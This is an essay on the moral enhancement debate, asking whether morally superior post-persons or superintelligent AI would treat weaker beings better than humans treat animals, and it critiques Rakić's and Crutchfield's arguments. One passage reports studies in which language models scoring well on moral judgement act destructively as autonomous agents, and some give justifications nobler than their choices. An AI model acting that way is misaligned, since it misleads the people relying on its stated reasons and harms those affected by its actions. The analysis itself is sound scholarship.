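# Would morally enhanced beings treat less capable ones better? The moral enhancement debate

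## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Moral enhancement is the deliberate improvement of an agent's motives, character or conduct, by any means from schooling to drugs and genetic change. Philosophers and bioethicists have argued about it steadily since 2008, mostly over whether it could work and whether anyone should try it. Part of that argument concerns the beings that enhancement might produce. If they reasoned about right and wrong better than humans do, cared about others more evenly and gave in to temptation less often, would they treat humans better than humans treat the animals in their power?

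Humans are the only species that argues about what it owes to others, but their treatment of animals is a discouraging precedent for how morally enhanced beings might treat less capable ones. In a 2013 journal article, *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar points out that people eat sentient animals because the meat is tasty and nourishing, and run painful and lethal experiments on them to learn about human disease. People do require researchers to limit the suffering and not to inflict it for frivolous reasons. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, add that the same people treat pets almost as persons and livestock as tools.

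It is hard to know what to conclude from how humans treat other animals. One could argue that moral reasoning doesn't protect less capable beings, since humans are capable of it and still slaughter animals. One could also argue that humans reason badly about animals, or reason well and ignore their conclusions, and that beings with more of the same abilities would go much further than animal welfare laws. The human record can't settle the matter alone, because humans surpass other animals in power as well as in moral ability. No other species has had comparable power, so we can't tell whether conscience makes humans treat animals better or worse than another species would in their position.

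### Knowing, caring and following through

"More moral" can mean several things. In *The Morality of Moral Neuroenhancement*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2015) lists eight possible measures, including moral understanding, virtue, responsibility and the rightness of what a person does. For the treatment of weaker beings, it is useful to consider an agent's moral capacity, meaning the abilities that moral conduct draws on, chiefly moral reasoning, concern for others and the will to act on one's own judgement. Any of these may improve without the others.

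Someone might conclude from her reading that battery farming is wrong, and be able to defend that conclusion against anyone who disagrees. Her moral knowledge has improved, but if she goes on buying the cheapest eggs, the hens have gained nothing. Someone else might become far more tender-hearted after nursing a sick dog, yet understand no better than before what he owes to animals he will never meet.

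Concern varies in breadth as well as strength. Its breadth is usually called impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. A devoted parent can have great concern for their child but very little impartiality. Being impartial doesn't require treating everyone alike, since a person and a hen, for example, have different interests.

Akrasia, the ancient Greek term for weakness of will, means acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. Vojin Rakić (2015) uses himself as an example in *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*. Tired, he gets on a bus and takes the last free seat before a woman in her ninth month of pregnancy can. He knows he shouldn't, so a better argument would not help him. Rakić has called this gap between belief and action "possibly the greatest predicament of our existence as moral beings".

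Overcoming akrasia, the failure to do what one believes is right, helps the weak only if one's beliefs are decent. A man who is sure that animals count for nothing, and always acts on that conviction, has no akrasia, but animals would be safer with someone who shared his belief and sometimes failed to act on it. In *Moral Blindness*, the British philosopher John Harris (2016) reports that his long dispute with Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu came to be partly about the difference between improving morality and merely making people more motivated to be moral.

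Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be morally required has at least some motive or reason to do it. But that motive may be weak, and other motives, such as wanting to sit down when tired, can outweigh it.

### Douglas's definition

In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Douglas defines moral enhancement in terms of motives, meaning the mental or neural states and processes that will cause a person to act unless an opposing motive prevents it. In his account, a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one may reasonably expect to give her morally better future motives, "taken in sum", than she would otherwise have had.

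The comparison is between all the motives a person would have after the change and all those she would have without it. Douglas uses the term counter-moral emotions for feelings that are bad motives in themselves or that interfere with good ones by impairing a person's reasoning or sympathy. His main examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse towards violent aggression. Yet even aggression can be useful, for instance when a bystander has to step in to stop an attack in the street. Weakening this impulse might deprive the bystander of a good motive on that occasion and still leave her motives better overall. What counts as better also varies from person to person. More sympathy would improve someone who feels little of it, but probably not someone it already overwhelms.

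Douglas requires only a reasonable expectation of success, because otherwise nobody could tell in advance whether a given drug was a moral enhancement. He also leaves the means open, so reflection and self-education count if they have the right expected effect. Moral enhancement through drugs, genetic change or other biomedical methods is usually called moral bioenhancement. Cognitive enhancement raises general mental abilities such as reasoning and memory, and whether it also makes people morally better is part of the debate.

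Douglas thinks that better motives tend to benefit other people, but he does not claim that an enhanced person will necessarily act more morally than before. A good motive can fail to have its intended effect, and a better set of motives can include some worse ones. A harm can also serve a moral purpose, as when a concern for justice leads someone to punish a wrongdoer. The punishment case matters for anyone who hopes that morally enhanced superiors would be kind, since the agent does harm because her motives are good. Agar's argument against creating beings of higher status relies on harms of much the same sort.

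The definition also doesn't fit a superior being built from scratch. Douglas compares an agent with the agent she would otherwise have been, and such a being has no alternative self. The only sensible comparison is with us.

### Behaving better and counting for more

So far "enhancement" has meant a change in how an agent behaves towards others. Agar distinguishes moral disposition enhancement, which makes an agent's motives, character or conduct morally better, from moral status enhancement, which strengthens a being's claim to benefits and to protection from harm. He asks readers to imagine cybernetic modifications that give a sheep mental powers identical to a human person's. The sheep would then be due the moral protections of a person, so its status would have risen, whether or not it treated others better.

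The vocabulary of status comes largely from Allen Buchanan's *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), which distinguishes moral standing from moral status. A being has standing if it "counts morally, in its own right". Status is comparative, so of two beings that both have standing, one may count for more than the other. Agar illustrates the ranking most people accept with a burning building, where it would be a mistake to rescue a rock instead of a cat, or the cat instead of a person. On this view, the cat has standing but a lower status than the person.

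"Person" is also a technical term here. In the Kantian sense that Buchanan prefers, persons are beings who can reason about what to do, answer to others for it and demand answers in return. A mere person meets that standard but no higher one, and has the moral status that existing humans have. A post-person would have a higher status. None is known to exist, and Buchanan doubts that any could. He treats personhood as a threshold, so someone already across it who became better at practical reasoning would be an enhanced person, not a post-person. Agar thinks a further threshold is likely.

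Writers use "post-person" in different senses. Agar ties the higher status to cognitive capacities that mere persons cannot fully describe, and assumes for the sake of his argument that post-persons will treat mere persons exactly as they deserve. Rakić ties it to the will. His post-persons always act in line with their moral reasoning, so they are free of akrasia by definition. There is some precedent for combining the two kinds of enhancement, since on certain Kantian views, as Douglas notes, a good will is both a desirable trait and what gives a being its status. But combining them makes it unclear whether the claim that post-persons would behave well is a prediction about powerful beings or a consequence of how the speaker defines the word.

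### What "reliably" adds

The weaker party needs the more capable one to behave well reliably, not just on average. That means behaving well under temptation, in situations nobody foresaw, and when the weaker party cannot retaliate.

Rakić's bus passenger fails when tempted. New situations pose a different problem, which research on language models has shown rather clearly. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses a distinction between moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is being able to give them for morally appropriate reasons. A system might imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments, and this would be hard to detect with a test made up of familiar cases.

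Good moral reasoning also doesn't guarantee good conduct. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that language models reason about morality better than an earlier benchmark of 1,000 cases had suggested. The benchmark scored the models' answers against guides written by humans. The new study had the models write the guides themselves, and these came closer to the human guides than the models' free answers had. However, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with good scores on moral judgement can act destructively once they work as autonomous agents and face conflicting goals or social pressure. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), an analysis of 13 models, found that some of them gave justifications that were distinctly more high-minded than their choices. These findings don't show what a far more capable being would do, but they do show that the gap between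 judging and acting is not unique to humans.

The ability to retaliate may matter most. People are generally decent to their equals, but equals can sue, gossip, take their business elsewhere or hit back, and it is hard to say how much of the decency would survive if they could not. If a much stronger being treats a weaker one well, that has to depend mostly on the stronger being itself, or on a third party able to restrain it. Animals such as hens cannot retaliate in these ways, so how humans treat animals is probably better evidence of how superior beings would behave than how humans treat one another.

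### From 2008 to the present

Douglas traces the discussion of status to a 2004 remark by Francis Fukuyama, a critic of the movement to enhance humans, who wondered what rights enhanced creatures would claim compared with the people left behind. The debate about motives took shape in 2008, when Douglas published his definition and Persson and Savulescu argued that humanity had an urgent duty to improve its moral character, because science was putting mass destruction within the reach of a few malevolent people. Buchanan's paper on status followed in 2009. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), Harris attacked the idea of targeting moral emotions, and Persson and Savulescu replied in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011).

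The two lines of debate met in February 2013, when the *Journal of Medical Ethics* printed Agar's article with a set of commentaries. In his introductory editorial, *The biomedical enhancement of moral status*, Russell Powell credited Buchanan with the first systematic treatment of the subject. According to Rakić, Robert Sparrow thought post-persons possible but undesirable, Persson and Douglas thought them possible and desirable, and Michael Hauskeller (arguably joined by David Wasserman) thought them unlikely but not undesirable. Rakić himself argued in a 2015 article that creating them is a duty.

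More recently, writers have raised the same worries about artificial minds. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) cites Agar for the possibility that artificial agents of superhuman moral status could have a legitimate claim on scarce resources, even to humanity's detriment. Bouneffouf and colleagues modelled the Shepherd Test, a proposed test of how a superintelligent system treats weaker agents, on human dealings with animals. To pass under their formula, a system must score well above one half on controlling weaker agents and on using them for its own ends, but its care for them only has to reach a bounded threshold. A factory farmer who cares for his dog might therefore score well. Bouneffouf and colleagues also expect a passing system to avoid "domesticating" humans, but it is hard to see how the formula would ensure that.

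In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks how a sentient superintelligence might judge the human race. One of his candidate principles is that morality rises with sentience. He gives it low confidence and says that no empirical evidence supports any principle on his list.

The debate has produced five positions. Rakić expects morally enhanced beings to be more reluctant to destroy us than we are to destroy other species. Harris relies on education and general cognitive enhancement because he thinks better reasoning corrects moral bias. Persson and Savulescu reply that reasoning is not enough and that motives must also improve, since it is easier to harm than to benefit. Agar holds that even superior beings who gave us everything we deserved might be right to sacrifice us. According to the orthogonality thesis, named by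 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can infer very little from how well a being reasons about how it will want to treat the weak.

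## The case that enhanced beings would treat weaker ones better

Rakić bases his case on people's existing scruples about animals. Most would mind wiping out chimpanzees or dogs more than wiping out cockroaches, and they more readily approve of experiments on rats that might improve human health than of killing animals for fur, ivory or horns. He takes this to show that many people doubt their right to sacrifice just any species, or to do it for anything less than a vital human interest. He does not conclude that people should never sacrifice other species.

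He then extends the argument to post-persons. Mere persons hesitate to destroy some of the species below them, even though their wills are weak. Post-persons, as he conceives them, don't have weak wills, so they would probably hesitate even more to destroy us. He calls this argument inductive, meaning that its premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it. He doesn't claim that its structure is better than that of Agar's argument, which extrapolates from the treatment of animals to the opposite conclusion.

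The strong can harm the weak without exterminating them. People who would be appalled at the idea of wiping out chickens still buy eggs from battery farms. Post-persons might object just as firmly to human extinction and still treat individual humans no better than we treat those chickens. The example of the rats is also a problem for Rakić's argument, because post-persons with scruples like ours would refuse to kill people for their skins but might well use them in medical research.

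Like Agar, Rakić doesn't rule out that post-persons would sacrifice us in a supreme emergency, where the sacrifice prevents a great harm, or in a supreme opportunity, where it secures a great benefit. But he predicts that they would do so less readily than we sacrifice animals.

### A debt to one's creators

Rakić also thinks post-persons would probably infer an additional duty to respect our rights, because they would owe their existence to our decision to create them. People have no such reason to spare animals, since animals did not decide to create humans.

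For Rakić, the debt post-persons would owe us for creating them depends on our having chosen freely to do so. He insists that moral enhancement must be voluntary, partly because he thinks coercion would diminish the moral standing of the beings it produced. He adds that post-persons would feel less obliged to people who had no say in creating them. In reply to a possible objection, he considers a woman conceived through rape who doesn't feel morally indebted to her mother for her existence. He answers that the mother never decided to bring her into being, whereas mere persons would have decided to create post-persons. Harris, in conversation with Rakić, disagreed with him about the debt.

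Ordinary children are a better test, because many parents decide to have them. Most people think that these parents take on duties to the child, but it is much less clear that the child owes them anything for existing, as opposed to being cared for. People who opposed the project, or who were born generations after it, took no part in the decision, so they may have no claim to gratitude. Rakić also allows that post-persons might be upgraded humans, who would owe their existence to their parents, like everyone else. Gratitude might tip a close decision in our favour, but it would be unwise to count on it for more.

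### If they decided to annihilate us

Rakić regards both of these arguments as probable only. He also offers what he considers a proof, which covers the case where the prediction fails. Even if morally enhanced post-persons decided to annihilate mere persons, he argues, their decision would necessarily be morally superior to our wish to go on existing. It rests on a syllogism:

1. Morally enhanced persons make better moral judgements than mere persons.
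2. Post-persons are, by definition, morally enhanced.
3. Therefore post-persons make better moral judgements than mere persons.

He concludes that anyone who cares about morality should accept and act on what post-persons judge to be morally preferable. Since we have a duty to improve our moral judgements, he argues, we have a duty to create such beings. He finds the wish to survive understandable, but doesn't think it justifies refusing. He suspects that worrying about the survival of the species is "a sort of species narcissism" when the danger is in the distant future, or when we would ourselves become the post-persons. His one practical concession is that we might hold off for now, or proceed gradually enough for people to prepare.

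The syllogism has a valid form, but it works only if "morally enhanced" means the same thing in both premises. Rakić considers enhanced morality to be the motivation to behave in line with our conceptions of morality. Enhancement of that kind makes a being more likely to act on its moral judgements, but it doesn't improve those judgements. If his tired bus passenger were enhanced, he would leave the seat free because of the same judgement he held before. So if being enhanced means acting on one's beliefs, the second premise is true by definition, but nothing supports the first. If it means having better beliefs, the first premise is nearly a truism, but the second doesn't follow from describing post-persons as free of akrasia.

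Rakić could fairly reply that he always meant moral enhancement to include both a better understanding of morality and a stronger inclination to act on it, as he says elsewhere in the same article. He had already equated full moral enhancement with comprehending morality and behaving morally in *The Choice Between Moral Enhancement and Ultimate Harm* (2013). Rakić and Ćirković repeat the syllogism in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2016) and require post-persons to have both.

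That repairs the syllogism only by definition, so we learn nothing about whether a particular drug, gene or training programme would produce a post-person. We might try to make such a being and instead get one with a very strong will and our own prejudices. Rakić warned of a related danger in 2013, that a human with superb intelligence but no comparable moral sense would use that intelligence to overpower her competitors.

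Even the repaired syllogism doesn't support Rakić's claim that a decision by post-persons to annihilate us would be superior "by necessity". Someone with better judgment is better on the whole, but not in every case, just as a better doctor still gets some diagnoses wrong that a worse one gets right. Rakić's claim would require post-persons to be incapable of judging worse than we do on any question. If beings who were usually wiser than us announced that we all ought to die, we would have some reason to think we had missed something, but also some reason to think they had made a mistake, and acting on that mistake could not be undone.

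The duty to create post-persons doesn't follow either. Creating someone better doesn't fulfil a duty to improve oneself, just as a woman who ought to improve her French can't do so by having a child who speaks it well.

Anyone who hopes that enhanced beings would treat us better faces a more basic difficulty, which is that only the inductive argument is about how we would fare. The deductive argument is about whether we would have any right to complain, and its conclusion would be the same however badly we fared.

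### The best people as a guide

Parker Crutchfield, of Western Michigan University's medical school, also thinks we should create morally superior beings, but he argues from the conduct of real people. In *Engendering Moral Post-persons* (2020), he points out that even if Agar is right that post-persons would be permitted to sacrifice us, it doesn't follow that they would. He proposes judging what they would probably do by looking at the morally best humans, because moral post-persons should have at least as much of the moral capacities that make those people so good. By moral capacities he means beliefs, motives, emotions and will, so his argument doesn't depend on willpower alone.

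He takes his account of the best people from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. Her *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (2010) starts with exemplars of moral goodness and defines virtue, duty and right action by reference to them, whereas most moral theories define goodness first and then use the definition to identify who has it. We pick out exemplars "through the emotion of admiration, not through a description", much as people could point to gold long before anyone knew its atomic structure.

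Admiration can be misplaced, so Zagzebski requires it to survive close observation and reflection. As Crutchfield reports her view, we admire what comes from within people more than what circumstances make them do, and acquired traits more than inborn ones. Among acquired traits, we admire concern for others more than self-interest. Crutchfield needs only the claim that exemplars put other people's interests before their own, so he doesn't defend the whole theory.

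One example he borrows from Zagzebski is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector and former thief in Lvov (now Lviv, Ukraine). When the Nazis liquidated the ghetto there in 1943, some Jews escaped into the sewers. Socha brought them food, medicine, games, prayer books and Sabbath candles until they could come out in July 1944, and then found them furnished rooms. They paid him at first, but he soon came to see saving them as his mission. He died in 1946 while saving his daughter from a Russian army truck.

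The other is Jean Vanier, a philosophy teacher who invited two men with mental disabilities to live with him and later founded L'Arche, a network of communities where volunteers and disabled people live together. Crutchfield uses L'Arche to argue that exemplars not only rescue people from disaster but also put them in a position to flourish. He expects post-persons to do the same for us, even intervening when we mistake our own interests.

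An exemplar who puts others first might give their interests more weight than her own, or she might count their interests among her own, so that the two never conflict. Crutchfield prefers the first reading because, if Socha had been pursuing his own interests all along, it would be hard to say why anyone should admire him. But Crutchfield thinks we would be safe on either reading, since an enhanced being that counted our interests among its own would harm itself by harming us.

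Socha is better evidence than he may seem, because the people in the sewer were entirely in his power and could not retaliate. Crutchfield notes that he could have taken their money, handed them over and claimed a reward as well. So at least one human being has behaved well under the conditions that would worry us most about a superior. But philosophers write about Socha because he was remarkable. To extend the argument to post-persons, Crutchfield needs the premise that they would be at least as good as him. He defends this premise partly by definition, saying that beings who weren't better than exemplars "wouldn't be moral post-persons". Rakić's repaired syllogism has the same problem.

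Crutchfield is more convincing about where the goodness comes from. Zagzebski's exemplars acquired their admirable traits, while post-persons might get theirs from a pill. He compares the baseball players Hank Aaron, who hit 755 home runs without drugs, and Barry Bonds, who hit 762 on steroids. We may admire Aaron more, but Bonds hit more home runs. In the same way, he thinks it is better for someone like Socha to be compelled to save people than to be free and leave them to die.

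### Whether exemplars serve only their equals

Crutchfield considers the objection that moral exemplars may put others first only when those others have the same moral status as they do. The Jews Socha rescued were his moral equals, though the Nazis denied it, and Crutchfield asks whether Socha would have done as much for chimpanzees. If not, morally better post-persons might be more devoted to one another, and we might gain nothing from it.

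He replies that agents of higher status care about a wider range of beings. Dogs promote the interests of very few others, if any. Chimpanzees seem to do so for a somewhat wider range, and people for a much wider one. Some people spend their lives helping animals at their own expense. Post-persons should therefore care about a wider range of beings than we do, and care more about those below them. He says our relation to them would not be like that of chimpanzees to us. In a note, he suggests that the pattern may arise because concern for others depends on moral agency, which develops with status.

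This is the most important step in his argument, but it is weakly supported. He bases the trend on only three points and cites no studies of any of them. It is also possible to care about many kinds of creature without caring much about each. Humans care about more kinds than any other species does, but they still run slaughterhouses. Socha was an exemplar because he put others' interests before his own, which takes much more than caring about them at all.

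Crutchfield also observes that people do more for a being the closer its status is to personhood. He treats this as part of the same pattern, but it could easily count against him. If concern declines as the gap in status grows, a post-person far above us might treat us much as we treat mice, even if one slightly above us might treat us nearly as an equal. His argument requires concern to widen faster than the gap grows, and the comparison of dogs, chimpanzees and people does not show that it would.

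L'Arche is a more relevant example than the sewers of Lvov, because its volunteers devote themselves to people who are less able than they are in many respects. It shows that a large difference in ability needn't prevent devotion. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the volunteers regard the people they live with as fully human, and presumably as their equals in status.

Morally enhanced beings might also harm us just by being good. The philosopher Alfred Archer has argued that they would raise the average standard of behaviour, making it harder for everyone else to earn praise and easier to attract blame. Crutchfield answers that fair blame depends on what a person is able to do, and that post-persons would have such different abilities that we would judge them by a separate standard and keep our own. That seems right about fairness, but it may not make the unenhanced feel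 any better.

If post-persons turned out to be nothing like the people we now admire, Crutchfield says, we would have chosen the wrong exemplars and misunderstood moral behaviour, so we would need post-persons even more, to correct us. But he was using those exemplars to predict how post-persons would behave. If kind post-persons would confirm the case for creating them and ruthless ones would strengthen it, he is no longer making a prediction. He has reached Rakić's conclusion by a different argument, that we should defer to morally superior beings whatever they decide.

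### What the inquiries found about Vanier

In the year Crutchfield's paper appeared, evidence emerged that Vanier, one of his two exemplars, may have been a wrong choice. In February 2020, some months after Vanier's death, L'Arche International (2020) published the results of an inquiry it had commissioned from GCPS, an independent British consultancy. Six women without disabilities, none of whom had known of the others' experiences, reported that Vanier had initiated sexual relations with them between 1970 and 2005, usually while acting as their spiritual guide. The inquiry found the relationships manipulative and emotionally abusive. It did not suggest that he had behaved this way with people who had intellectual disabilities, and the leaders of L'Arche wrote that the considerable good he had done was "not in question".

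A panel of six researchers then spent two years on the history, conducting 119 interviews and examining some 1,400 private letters. L'Arche Study Commission's *Abuse and psychological coercion* (2023), which summarizes their findings, counts 25 women known to have experienced a sexual act or intimate gesture in their relationship with Vanier, and presumes there were more. Some of the women the researchers dealt with called themselves victims, and others called themselves consenting partners. The researchers knew of no abuse of disabled people.

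They traced Vanier's practices to Thomas Philippe, a Dominican priest whom the Catholic Church had condemned in 1956 for sexual abuse that he justified with false mysticism. Vanier and a few others founded L'Arche mainly to reunite with Philippe. The L'Arche Study Commission calls the work with disabled people a "screen" for that reunion, but also says that there was a sincere intention to serve them from the start.

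None of this refutes the claim that true exemplars put others first. Socha is still an exemplar, and so perhaps are many of the volunteers. In L'Arche International's *The Study Commission presents its report on Jean Vanier and Thomas Philippe* (2023), the organisation's leaders say that the life of its members, not its founder, justifies it. As far as anyone knows, Vanier did treat the less able people in his care well. But the women who came to him for guidance were also vulnerable, and his concern for the people in his care did not protect them.

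Vanier's case damages the method of picking exemplars. Colleagues, bishops and biographers had observed him for decades, which weakens the reply Zagzebski could make, that he never really passed her test because he would not have survived close enough observation. According to the commission, his reputation for holiness kept victims from speaking out, and he used it as a means of seduction. Reflection can correct a feeling only if the relevant facts come to light, and here people's admiration helped to hide them.

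Other writers have noticed the weakness. *The use of biographical narratives in exemplarist moral education* describes a tension in basing a theory on human exemplars when some of them may later prove far from exemplary. Karger (2024), in *Moral Exemplarism in the Key of Christ*, asks how we can reliably tell who is admirable, and proposes basing the theory on Christ as a single model. That may satisfy Christians, but it would be of limited use for assessing a new kind of being. We would have to judge post-persons by whether we admired what we saw of them, and they would presumably be much better than Vanier at managing our impressions.

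Vanier's ideas are as troubling as his conduct. The commission found a passage cut from his doctoral thesis in moral philosophy, on Aristotle's ethics, that distinguishes an ordinary morality, based mainly on reason and obedience, from another for "mystics and saints" whom the Holy Spirit reserves for himself. The commission also describes his theology as justifying some of what he did by appeal to a life "above" the moral law. Rakić's post-persons would by definition have better judgement, which Vanier plainly lacked. But the weaker party can't tell whether a being meets that definition when all it has to go on is the being's reputation for moral insight and request for trust. Anyone who followed Rakić's advice to accept the judgement of moral superiors would first have to be sure of having found one.

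Vanier's teaching on authority left the limits on a leader's power mostly to the leader's own conscience. The commission gives several reasons why practices like his did not spread more widely through L'Arche, including the communities' rapid growth, checks by public authorities and the presence of outside professionals.

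## The case that better reasoning corrects moral bias

Rakić and Crutchfield expect enhanced beings to treat us well because they would have stronger wills or better characters. Harris relies instead on clear thinking, because he believes that people who treat others badly have often made a mistake about the facts or in reasoning from them. On that view, a being that made fewer mistakes would do less harm.

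Harris considers only two kinds of moral enhancement reliable, now or in the foreseeable future. One is the socialization, education and supervision that parents and teachers have always provided. The other is general cognitive enhancement, which doesn't single out "ethical" abilities. He thinks attempts to pick out particular moral emotions and strengthen or weaken them are unlikely to succeed.

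### Harris on prejudice and emotion

Douglas thinks that a biomedical treatment might one day weaken racial aversion directly. Harris doubts that racism is a brute reaction in the way a fear of spiders may be. He thinks racists more likely hold false beliefs about the people they dislike, or generalize recklessly from a few cases. If so, the obvious treatment is to teach them the facts and how to reason, perhaps with the help of a cognitive enhancer.

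Medicine provides an example of this kind of failure. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that newborns hardly felt pain. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had smaller stress responses and fewer complications, and practice changed. The babies couldn't speak for themselves, and better evidence helped them without anyone having to make the surgeons kinder, though the surgeons already cared about babies.

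Harris distrusts direct changes to emotion because he doubts that anyone could make them precise enough. As Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, point out, he draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson to argue that strong negative emotions are sometimes the right response. Someone who finds out that a nurse has been hitting his patients ought to be angry. A drug that made her less hostile to foreigners might also make her less angry with the nurse, whereas a good argument could change her mind about foreigners and leave her anger at the nurse alone. (Harris also objects that such drugs would threaten our freedom to do wrong, which is a separate argument.)

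Persson and Savulescu would hold back cognitive enhancement unless moral enhancement accompanied it. Harris also worries that people would meanwhile go on dying of diseases that cleverer researchers might have cured. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese add that waiting would delay moral enhancement as well, which Persson and Savulescu admit depends on significant scientific advances.

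Harris may be too optimistic about racism. False beliefs about a group can cause an aversion to it, but they can also be excuses for an existing aversion. If a racist gives up one belief when somebody refutes it and then finds another, teaching him more facts will not do much good, and making him more intelligent might only help him find better excuses.

### Whether the two can come apart

According to Harris, moral enhancement must "in a large part, consist of cognitive enhancement". Carter and Gordon go further and argue that nobody can properly aim at either kind of enhancement without aiming at part of the other.

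Carter and Gordon classify enhancements by what they aim at. Cognitive enhancement, in their view, aims at cognitive flourishing, and they accuse Persson and Savulescu of equating this with having as much knowledge as possible. To show the difference, they imagine two people. Derek has memorized so many sports statistics that his relationships are suffering and he can't make sensible everyday decisions. Matilda knows plenty of science and accepts a long list of sound advice on how to live from a newspaper columnist without asking why any of it is true. Carter and Gordon think both have defective cognitive lives despite their knowledge, because Derek lacks practical wisdom, or knowing how to live well, and Matilda lacks theoretical wisdom, a deep understanding of important subjects.

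They also argue that wisdom is a moral good as well as a cognitive one. Nobody can live well without knowing how, and almost everyone who writes about wisdom assumes that a wise person can't be wicked. So anyone who tries to improve a mind in the full sense is also trying to make its owner morally better.

The argument in the other direction is about emotions. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which involve feelings such as gratitude, anger and guilt. Many philosophers think such feelings contain judgements. Martha Nussbaum holds that being angry with someone simply is judging that they have wronged you. If that is right, improving people's moral emotions requires improving some of their judgements.

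This is a good objection to banning one kind of enhancement and requiring the other, but a much weaker reason to expect cleverer beings to be kinder. Carter and Gordon accept that neither kind of enhancement is sufficient for the other, so their claim is about what enhancers should aim at. A pill that doubled Derek's memory would only let him remember more statistics. Carter and Gordon might say that it had not made him flourish, but he would still have a formidable memory and no idea how to treat his friends. It is also disputable whether wisdom excludes wickedness, and Dennis Whitcomb, whose survey of the subject they rely on, doubts that it does.

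The point about emotions has a similar limit. Nussbaum calls emotions "cognitive" only in the sense that they involve receiving and processing information. A lifelong grudge is cognitive in that sense, but nobody would expect a better memory to cure it. People who know that flying is safe can still be terrified on a plane.

Gordon's later work with Ragonese also depends on separating cognitive from moral enhancement in practice. They propose giving cognitive enhancement first to the scientists trying to develop moral enhancement. Once a safe version of moral enhancement exists, members of the public would have to accept it before they could receive cognitive enhancement. This requirement would be unnecessary if cognitive enhancement also made people good.

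Carter and Gordon suggest asking whether any proposed enhancement would lead people to treat each other better or worse, and in what circumstances. Answering this for better reasoning requires looking at the particular mistakes it might correct.

### Favouring one's own group

People readily divide others into groups and favour their own, even when the division means nothing. In *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970), the social psychologist Henri Tajfel described a study in which he showed 48 Bristol schoolboys pictures by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. Tajfel told each boy whether he belonged with Klee's admirers or Kandinsky's, but had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between other boys, whom he knew only by number and group. He could not give himself anything.

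Most of the boys gave more to members of their own group. Many accepted a smaller payment for their own group to beat the other group by more. Psychologists have since found the same tendency in many places. Ronald Fischer and Crysta Derham (2016), who pooled studies from 18 societies, found that its strength varies with culture.

Anyone far away, foreign or of another species starts out as an outsider. If boys will give strangers less because of their supposed taste in painting, the difference between enhanced and unenhanced beings would be a much more obvious dividing line. Harris could say that the boys had no reason for what they did, and that a boy who asked himself why a Kandinsky admirer deserved less would have had no answer. That seems right if the boy was trying to be fair, but if he was trying to win, he had made no mistake for better reasoning to correct.

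### Insensitivity to numbers

The value of saving 4,500 lives should not depend on whether a few thousand other people remain at risk or a few hundred thousand. But in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found that people rated an aid programme that saved a fixed number of lives as significantly more beneficial when fewer people were at risk overall. In another of their studies, participants required a medical treatment to save many more lives to deserve a fixed amount of funding when the disease had more potential victims.

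One explanation is that people grasp proportions more easily than totals. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) observes that a number of lives has no obvious scale, whereas a proportion runs from 0 to 100%. Ten deaths seem catastrophic in a community of 200 but negligible in a population of millions. *Scope insensitivity* (Dickert and colleagues, 2015) describes another possibility, that people value each additional life saved less than the one before.

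The evidence is weaker than it once looked. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate the first two studies by Fetherstonhaugh's team, using 4,500 lives out of either 11,000 or 250,000. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a mixed outcome. Three attempts to replicate the first study found the opposite effect.

Where the bias occurs, it is worst for beings who suffer in great numbers. Farmers kill tens of billions of chickens a year, so a reform that spared a million would help only a tiny fraction of them, though it would make just as much difference to each chicken spared. *Compassion fade* is the usual name for concern that shrinks as the number of victims grows. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that it extends to animals, but only among people who aren't environmentalists.

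Of these biases, this one looks most like a plain error because, as the conservation paper argues, knowing about victims one can't help is no reason to do less for those one can. A simple prompt also seems to reduce it. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants, in which people became more sensitive to the number in need if they first said what they would give to help one person. The prompt didn't have to make donors more compassionate to have this effect.

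### The victim with a name

Small and colleagues paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some participants read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her picture. Others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans. Those who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, while those who read the statistics gave an average of $1.17.

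Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people respond more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson removed almost all of the difference, but it did so by reducing gifts to Rokia, which fell to $1.36. Gifts to the statistical victims stayed about the same, at $1.26. In another study by the same team, Rokia received $2.38 when she appeared alone and $1.43 when the statistics appeared beside her. People who had just done arithmetic problems gave her about half as much as people who had just answered questions about their feelings.

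Small and colleagues explain this by saying that an identified victim arouses sympathy and a statistic mostly doesn't. Careful thought can override sympathy but can't easily create it. Donors may not even need to know who the victim is. In an earlier experiment they describe, people gave more to house a needy family when the charity said it had already selected the family than when it said it would, although it never told them which family. People who don't yet exist and animals in a shed of thousands would therefore be at a particular disadvantage. By contrast, people gave more than $48,000 to rescue one dog stranded on a ship adrift in the Pacific.

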